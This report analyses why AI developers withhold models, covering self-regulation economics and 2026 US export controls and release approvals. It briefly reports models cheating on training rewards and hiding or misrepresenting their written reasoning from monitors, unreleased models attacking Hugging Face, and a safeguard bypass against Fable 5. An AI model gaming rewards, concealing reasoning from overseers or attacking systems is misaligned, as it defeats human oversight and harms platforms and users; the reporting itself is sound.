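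A developer can also withhold a model from customers in order to use it for research. It should keep using the model internally if it wants a research lead. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have models build better models, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

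Internal use alone cannot establish this motive, because every developer tests new models in-house and a company that fears outside misuse may still trust its own staff. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is only slight evidence against the motive, because two weeks is a short delay. Stronger evidence for the research motive would be a model that passed its safety tests but stayed off the market while the company's researchers kept using it. The pause on general release may eventually provide such a case.

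### The claim that the warnings were marketing

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted release of Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to telling people a bomb is about to fall on them and then offering to sell them a "bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman also suggested that some people in technology use safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands.

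Altman was describing a competitor, and OpenAI was itself restricting a cybersecurity model to vetted users that month. The $100 million in his comparison matched the value of the free use Anthropic had offered its partners.

Stratechery makes a more careful case, concluding that Anthropic's original caution was justified and that the company believes its own warnings. It still sympathizes with the cynics, because Anthropic released a public version only two months after describing the model as too dangerous for the public. It also asks why a company so worried about the model would resist the government's attempt to restrict it. In its view, the company's employees, mission and business all favor the same choices, so its safety decisions regularly turn out to be good for business.

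Britain's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI tested the model and found significant advances, along with some limits. This is evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity, because an invented danger should have looked much smaller under outside testing. But an accurate warning can still attract customers, so the tests don't show how much the company valued the attention.

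### Why the rise in Anthropic's shares proves little

Investors evidently did not think Amodei's announcement of the delay and the pause had ruined Anthropic's prospects. The company's shares opened roughly 7 per cent higher on 30 November, the day of the announcement. They closed 15.86 per cent higher, while the Nasdaq Composite index gained 1.45 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic's market value increased by about $190 billion that day.

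It is much harder to say that investors rewarded restraint. Anthropic's shares had fallen as low as $73.85 the week before, below the $83 at which the company first sold them, and had already had one double-digit gain on the Friday, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean market report, mentions greater trust in the company as one explanation for Monday's rise and bargain-hunting as another. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also rose that day, by 7.4 per cent.

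Investors also learned that day that Anthropic's models had found a weakness in new encryption methods, and shares in several cybersecurity companies jumped. The discovery may have raised Anthropic's price too, by showing how capable its unreleased models were. Investors may already have known some of the news about restraint, because the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, though it is unclear whether this was the same delay.

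One day's trading is not enough to separate these causes. It also cannot show why Anthropic paused, because the company decided before it knew how investors would react.

### Pressure from staff

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees thought executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety.

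Their concern was partly technical. Developers train models by rewarding them for success at tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have monitored models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before answering. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

The sources were anonymous, and the article does not say what share of employees agreed with them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Amodei later confirmed part of the account (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining.

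If staff pressure produces restraint, new measures should follow open dissent and address what employees fear, including training and internal use. Anthropic's measures fit this pattern, but the article is unlikely to have caused all of them. The prospectus had disclosed a pretraining delay by 19 November, and employees may have been pressing for change privately well before then. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. AI companies have a commercial reason to listen to their staff, because researchers who leave often join a competitor. Stratechery links OpenAI's loss of its lead partly to internal conflict that drove many of its people to Anthropic.

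People inside and outside the two companies have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent customers from misusing the models, but it would not solve the problem of controlling them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July, unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

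Some of those involved want companies to keep their strongest models private and sell products made with them, for instance in science and mathematics. A company that did this would lose less revenue by withholding a model, so it could afford to do so for much longer.

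## How the prospect of licensing changes what developers do

A developer may also hold back a model to make a binding law less likely or milder. If companies appear to be controlling a danger themselves, voters and politicians may see less need for a law. Economists who study pollution call this kind of voluntary restraint pre-emptive self-regulation. Their work also explains why companies often leave the restraint to one another.

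### How companies keep a law away

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that people will campaign for a law only if they expect it to be worth more to them than the time and money it takes to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. Companies can prevent a campaign by giving people part of what they want in advance.

Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $100 million to a state's residents, and a successful campaign for it would cost them $40 million. They would campaign and gain a net $60 million. Now suppose the companies first clean up voluntarily, by an amount worth $65 million to the residents. The law would add only $35 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so the residents don't campaign. They are $5 million better off than if they had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid the rest of the clean-up, which is often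 the most expensive part.

The three economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in US states. They could not observe the threat of a law, so they used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in, and found that companies cut their releases more where membership was higher. The stand-in is imperfect because a state with many conservationists also has many customers, employees and neighbours who dislike pollution, and companies may have been responding to them rather than to the threat of a law. Lyon later discussed other explanations for voluntary clean-ups, including the possibility that pollution is a sign of waste, so reducing it saves money.

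Later experiments tested more directly whether voluntary action weakens demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, and that the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Restraint by a single AI developer should therefore reduce demand for strict regulation less than restraint by the whole industry would.

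### The developer's calculation

A short formula captures the decision. The company chooses the amount of restraint, r, that minimises

c(r) + p(r)L

where c(r) is the cost of the restraint, p(r) is the chance of a licensing law given that restraint, and L is what the law would cost the company. The company should keep adding restraint until one more step costs as much as it saves. The saving is the fall in the chance of the law multiplied by the law's cost. In symbols, c′(r) = −p′(r)L. If even the first step costs more than it saves, the company does best to do nothing.

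For example, if a law would cost the company $10 billion, cutting the chance that it passes by 4 percentage points is worth $400 million. A month's delay that achieves this and costs $200 million is therefore worthwhile. A second month that costs $300 million and cuts the chance by another 2 points is not worthwhile, because those 2 points are worth only $200 million.

A developer's incentive to show restraint depends on how much restraint changes the chance of a law, which can be very little even when a law is likely. If legislators have already decided, a developer gains nothing politically by waiting. Restraint may also make the law milder instead of less likely, in which case L falls too.

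Lobbying can also lower the chance of a law, often for much less money than voluntary restraint. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models that chance as the outcome of a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby. In May 2026, technology billionaires persuaded President Trump to back off an executive order that would have put new AI models through extended government review (Fortune, 2026). According to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, the White House adviser David Sacks talked Trump out of it at the last minute. A company that can stop a regulation with a few conversations has little reason to delay a product to prevent one.

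### Bargaining with officials

Officials can also offer not to pursue a law if a company voluntarily accepts certain limits. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) showed that when there is only one company, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off. How strict the agreement is depends on how likely the law is. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) explained that it also depends on each side's bargaining power.

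An agreement can turn out weaker or stronger than the law, as a simplified example shows. In this example, a law makes a developer wait 10 weeks before each major release, at a cost of $1 billion a week. A voluntary wait costs $0.8 billion a week because it involves less paperwork. Officials care about the expected number of weeks the developer waits.

- If the law has a 50 per cent chance, the company expects to lose $5 billion without a deal, so it will accept a voluntary wait of up to about six weeks. Officials expect five weeks on average without a deal, so they will accept anything longer. Every possible agreement is weaker than the law.
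- If the law has a 90 per cent chance, the company will accept up to about 11 weeks, and officials will insist on at least nine. Officials who bargain well can get more than the law would have given them.

In this example, no agreement can be stricter than the law unless the law has more than an 80 per cent chance of passing. A company that fears a strict agreement may therefore adopt milder restraints early, before officials can credibly threaten to legislate.

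A deal of this kind also requires a government that can keep its side. The White House can withdraw an executive order, but it cannot promise that Congress, California or the EU will not legislate. An AI developer that sells worldwide therefore gets less in return for its restraint than a factory that answers to one regulator.

### Why each company prefers the others to act

When there are several companies, each has an incentive to free-ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without paying for it. Suppose that four developers face a law that would cost each of them $10 billion, and that restraint costs a company $1 billion and cuts the chance of the law by 5 percentage points. A company that acts alone spends $1 billion to reduce its own expected costs by $0.5 billion, even though it reduces the group's by $2 billion.

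| Companies that show restraint | Fall in the chance of a law | Net gain to each company that does | Net gain to each company that does not | Net gain to all four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | – | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 5 points | −$0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | 10 points | $0 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 | 15 points | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 4 | 20 points | $1 billion | – | $4 billion |

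The four companies do best when all of them show restraint, but any one of them could then raise its own gain from $1 billion to $1.5 billion by dropping out. That half-billion-dollar advantage holds whatever the others do. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes safety promises in general as a prisoner's dilemma too, in which companies that ignore safety gain an advantage over those that respect it.

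A company with more at stake may act anyway. If a licensing law would cost one developer more than $20 billion, its own expected saving from a 5-percentage-point fall in the chance of the law passing would exceed the $1 billion it spends.

Officials can also change the incentives by tying the law to what the whole industry does. Suppose the chance of the law falls by 15 percentage points only if at least three of the four companies show restraint. Once three have joined, none of them wants to leave, because leaving would save $1 billion but cost $1.5 billion. The fourth still benefits without joining. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) reports a similar result from a model of an industry that had to meet a joint pollution target or pay a tax. Some of the companies had reason to take part despite the free-riding.

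Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, studied pollution from many scattered sources, such as run-off from farms. They showed that officials can design a threatened tax so that polluters meet the target and nobody ever pays the tax. If a threat works perfectly, no law follows, so the companies' restraint looks entirely voluntary and their motive is hard to detect afterwards.

### When restraint makes a law more likely

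The formula allows for restraint to make a law more likely, and this may happen in AI. When a developer announces that its new model is too dangerous to sell, officials may be hearing about the danger for the first time, from the people who know most about it. When a factory cuts its emissions, by contrast, officials learn little new about the chemical.

Restraint can reassure officials about the company while alarming them about the product. If, in the four-company example, the reassurance cuts the chance of a law by 5 percentage points and the alarm raises it by 15, the law becomes 10 points more likely. That adds $1 billion to each company's expected costs, on top of the $1 billion the cautious company spent on restraint. Its rivals then have a financial reason to play down the warning, whatever they believe about the danger. Sam Altman dismissed the restricted release of Claude Mythos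 Preview as marketing, which is consistent with this motive, but nothing he said confirms it.

Restraint can also help legislators by giving them a practice to copy. Wildeford argues that companies need to show that a practice works voluntarily before governments write it into law, and that promises carry an implicit threat, because a company that breaks them may provoke public anger and government action. A law modelled on one developer's existing practice would cost that developer less than it would cost the others. This gives critics grounds to suspect regulatory capture, where the rules serve the companies they regulate.

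Voluntary restraint is most likely to alarm officials more than it reassures them when they know little beforehand, the evidence of danger is convincing, and competitors are close behind. Officials cannot infer from one company's caution what the others will do. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) noted that other models would soon match Mythos and that their developers might be less cautious.

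### Testing Sacks's account of the Mythos warning

Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has blamed Anthropic for the government's growing interest in controlling AI. On a podcast in June 2026, he said that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". He said this "spiked the cortisol level" and worried everyone (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). He added that there was "some truth" to the concern about the model's abilities.

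Sacks is not a neutral witness, because he had a strong motive to attribute the pressure for regulation to one company's publicity. He had accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" the previous autumn, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He opposed the stricter order in May, and in September he told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)).

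But officials on the other side of the argument describe a similar sequence of events. Raw Story reports that the preview and staged rollout of Mythos set off days of round-the-clock calls in the administration, and that one senior official called it a "red flashing light". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-enabled attacks could destabilise the banks, and was angry when Sacks got the order scrapped. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) also attributes the administration's harder line partly to greater awareness of the security risks of models like Mythos.

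Sacks's account is weakest in suggesting that the government would otherwise have stayed out. One source told Axios that, before Mythos appeared, officials were already working on a framework for testing the models that governments use (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)). Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) describes the announcement as accelerating existing efforts to shape AI policy. The warning probably sped up government action, but some of that action was coming anyway.

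It is also hard to tell how much officials were alarmed by Anthropic's warning and how much by the abilities it described. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). If Anthropic had said nothing, officials might have learned of the danger a few weeks later from another company, or from an attack, which would probably have frightened them more. Anthropic also withheld the model, published detailed evidence of what it could do and met senior officials all at once, so no one can say how much of the alarm the withholding alone caused.

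Remarks by Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, are one sign that withholding Mythos mattered. On 6 May, he said that the White House was considering a process by which future models would be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". (The FDA approves medicines in the United States.) He described a government-wide effort to test Mythos before its release. Officials had time for this because Anthropic had not yet put the model on general sale, and Hassett wanted to do the same with other companies' models.

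Whether this backfired depends on what Anthropic wanted. The AI Daily Brief reports Sacks's claim that the company itself had asked for government regulation of Mythos. If so, the warning succeeded politically, although Anthropic did not get the kind of regulation it wanted. The immediate causes of the government's export controls in June were a report from Amazon that users could get around the safeguards and a dispute over foreign access (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Anthropic had already put a version of the model on general sale, so the controls were a reaction more to that release than to its earlier restraint.

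### Withholding a product where rules already exist

Some companies keep products out of places that already regulate them. Their decision depends on what they would earn there, the cost of complying and the risk of a fine, and no longer on the chance that a law will pass. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

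Meta's main complaint concerned the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, not the new AI Act. A month earlier, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, it had paused a plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Fines under the privacy law can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or more than $5 billion for Meta. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, which had kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU. Uncertainty about how EU regulators would apply the law therefore seems to have mattered more than its wording.

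Fear of licensing does not explain this decision, because neither law required developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Safety does not explain it either, because Meta published the models' weights that September. The terms of use gave no rights to EU-based developers, but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with the models.

A company may also withhold a product to pressure legislators, since customers who miss out may blame the law. In September 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined other business leaders in an open letter complaining that inconsistent regulation was making Europe less competitive. Meta may have withheld the models partly to support that argument, but this is an inference. If it did, it was trying to persuade politicians that an existing law was too costly, which is close to the opposite of pre-emptive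 self-regulation.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is the clearest American case of promises made in place of a law. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, protect model weights from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio.

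The companies promised much less about release. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text does not explain how test results should affect the decision to deploy a model. The companies agreed to release weights "only when intended", but the text does not specify when that should be. A company could keep these promises and never withhold a model. The bargaining theory predicts this sort of agreement when a law is unlikely, as a licensing law was in a divided Congress.

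Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The companies said they meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The commitments did not prevent President Biden from signing an executive order three months later that required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. Congress passed no licensing law, but there is no good evidence that it would have passed one without the commitments.

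The companies' motives are also unclear. In May 2023, two months before the announcement, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. A company determined to avoid licensing would be unlikely to ask for it. But a company risks little by publicly requesting a law that is unlikely to pass, and OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The companies may have hoped that the commitments would make a stricter law less likely, but this is an inference.

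### Whether fear of licensing has held models back

The closest thing to direct evidence is a May 2026 Axios report, in which anonymous sources at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House's plans for vetting models. According to Axios, the companies recognised "the need to partner with the government to avoid more draconian steps". That is the reasoning behind pre-emptive self-regulation, but the sources were discussing cooperation with officials and did not say that any company had delayed or withheld a model to avoid stricter measures.

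The timing of the best-known cases also counts against the theory. If fear of licensing drove restraint, developers would hold back more when a law looked likely. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when no American licensing law for language models was in prospect. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, when such a law was still a remote possibility, after an administration hostile to regulation had spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety measures.

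Anthropic had another political reason to be careful that spring. The Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and relations with the White House improved during talks that covered Mythos. The company may have seen restraint as a way to regain officials' trust. No public statement supports that reading, and even if it is correct, Anthropic would have been seeking better treatment from one administration rather than acting out of fear of licensing.

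Anthropic's conduct in Washington fits the theory even less well. USAfrica (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company was urging lawmakers to oppose a federal bill that would have stopped states from passing their own AI rules. A company mainly concerned with avoiding regulation would have supported the bill. Later, in the essay announcing Anthropic's own pause, Amodei went further and asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

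A company can still want one kind of law and fear another. When the government restricted its models in June, Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Miami Herald). Anthropic had reason to exaggerate, because it was objecting to an order against itself. But if it even partly believed this, an arbitrary licensing system would hurt it far more than a predictable one, and it would have good reason to show restraint in the hope of getting predictable rules. Only the incentive is documented, not whether it influenced what Anthropic did.

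Government influence on release decisions became much clearer once officials had shown they would act. Anthropic says it obtained the government's explicit approval before releasing Claude Fable 5, although no statute required this. Later that June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, that it was restricting the release at the government's request, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It also cited uncertainty about the model's risks, so caution may have played some part. But OpenAI was responding to officials who had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, so its restraint was closer to obeying a licensing authority than to trying to prevent one.

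## How the United States came to approve releases without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that expressly declined to create a licensing system for AI models. Ten days later, his administration forced two of Anthropic's models offline. By the end of the month, OpenAI was holding back a model at the government's request. It launched the model broadly only after officials approved it in July, though Congress had passed no law giving anyone the power to approve releases.

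### The executive order of 2 June

In May, the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order after it had already invited top AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other outsiders could use it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order set the period at 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

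The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its unfinished model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. Those 30 days would come before release to the partners, so the public might wait longer. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

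Taking part was voluntary. The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applied only to that section, and another clause preserved all of agencies' existing statutory powers. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export-control law without breaching the order's wording.

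### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities,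 which other public models could also find. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) added that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

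Export controls usually work from a published list. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, for a licence. BIS can also tell a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular item now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

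The letter affected people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's home country. Commerce considered letting someone use the model to be a release. Anthropic therefore had to cut off everyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

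The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, and a company that had verified its users' nationality could have kept serving them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the order would take the models away from everyone and wanted that result. This is an inference about their intentions, but the article also cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security had improved, a reason that would apply to American users as much as to foreign ones.

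### The legal authority

The letter relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

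It is even less certain that using a hosted model is an export, because the user never gets the model's weights or source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares hosted models with ordinary software, which a company can give in machine-readable form to a foreign national in the United States without making a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

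The government could reply that access to a hosted model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because rivals can distill the model. Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use tools for cyberattacks. This would justify controlling those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

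Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it novel and uncertain. Both treat the model's weights as the clearest case of controlled technology. But the weights never left Anthropic's computers, so controlling them would have affected some of the company's staff but none of its ordinary customers. The government's legal case was therefore weakest for the part of the order that took the models offline.

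### How a company can contest a directive

A company can apply for the licence, but Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no criteria for getting one. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked what would persuade the department to restore access, how long it would take and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for controls on emerging technology.

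Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement. Commerce can therefore impose the requirement more easily than it can grant the licence.

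A company can also sue, as Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It told the court that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the need for an injunction. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the directive would survive a challenge by Anthropic, partly because the government had improvised its use of the law.

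Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows how long a lawsuit can take. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the supply-chain-risk label the Pentagon had applied early in the year, and in August called the measures illegal and baseless. A related case was still pending in an appeals court. Since a frontier model earns much of its money in the first few months after release, a developer could win its case and still lose most of the model's value, so temporary relief would matter more to it than the final judgment.

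Anthropic negotiated instead. This was faster, but it left the legal questions unanswered and gave the government commitments that a court might not have ordered.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that an annex named the partners. The public still could not use Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. Officials knew who the partners were, whereas a public release would have let anyone sign up for Fable 5.

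Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The models had been offline for 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, describes the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing it and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

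Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interfered more often with harmless programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's evidence that the original danger was small. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

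Anthropic was defending its own product, but others agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Kessler told the House that the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Lutnick's letter had not included that evaluation, so outsiders could not compare it with the other assessments. On the published evidence, the government took a widely used model offline over a flaw that gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

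### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two days before Mythos 5 partly returned, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company's next model to go to a short list of partners first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

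OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It began a limited preview that day instead, and Altman announced the change as "bad news". The company accepted the restriction as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", but it objected to making customer-by-customer approval permanent. This position was sensible whatever OpenAI thought of the risks, because a company that sells to the general public loses far more from being limited to about 20 customers than from a predictable test before launch.

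Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". The preview had lasted 12 days. OpenAI got its approval faster than Anthropic got Fable 5 back, and no customer lost a model already in use. This gives developers a strong practical reason to consult officials before a launch, even if they consider the government's legal powers weak.

### The unpublished framework of August

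The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the executive order's deadline, but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that several senators had written to ask for details.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. But neither concern explains why the government would keep the procedure secret. It could publish its deadlines, which offices make the decisions, and how to object to them without revealing any test questions.

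When asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can legally decline the review, but it then risks an export-control letter.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Several writers have called the result a de facto licensing system. The table compares the arrangements with the parts of a true licensing system.

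| Part of a licensing system | Position in the United States in August 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the models covered | The NSA director designates models after classified tests | Yes, but the threshold is secret |
| Duty to get approval before release | No statute imposes one; OpenAI waited when officials asked | In practice only |
| Standard for approval | The government has published none | Unknown |
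| Power to refuse | Officials can ask for a delay and threaten export controls | Partial, because the controls cover only foreign nationals |
| Power to revoke | Commerce used it on 12 June and reserved the right to do so again | Yes, for hosted models |
| Penalties | Civil and criminal penalties under export-control law | Yes, but for breaking the controls rather than for the release itself |
| Appeal | No special procedure; a company can go to court | No |

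The label fits best when the government withdraws a model. It fits less well before release, because the only evidence from the summer is the government's handling of GPT-5.6 and an unnamed person's account that officials approved Fable 5. Even if officials did approve Fable 5, Anthropic got less than a licence would have given it, because Commerce restricted the model three days after it went on sale and there was no published standard that the company could show it had met.

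Another gap is that export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which would probably protect a model whose weights anyone can download better than a hosted one. The Commerce Department would have to act before the developer published the weights.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step did. The administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, it says, a president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank opposes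 this administration on much else. But the objection applies to any administration that keeps its rules secret, because outsiders could not detect such favouritism.

Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the free-market R Street Institute calls the June directive the preclearance system that the executive order had disclaimed, applied with even less process than the voluntary framework.

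### The case for early federal involvement

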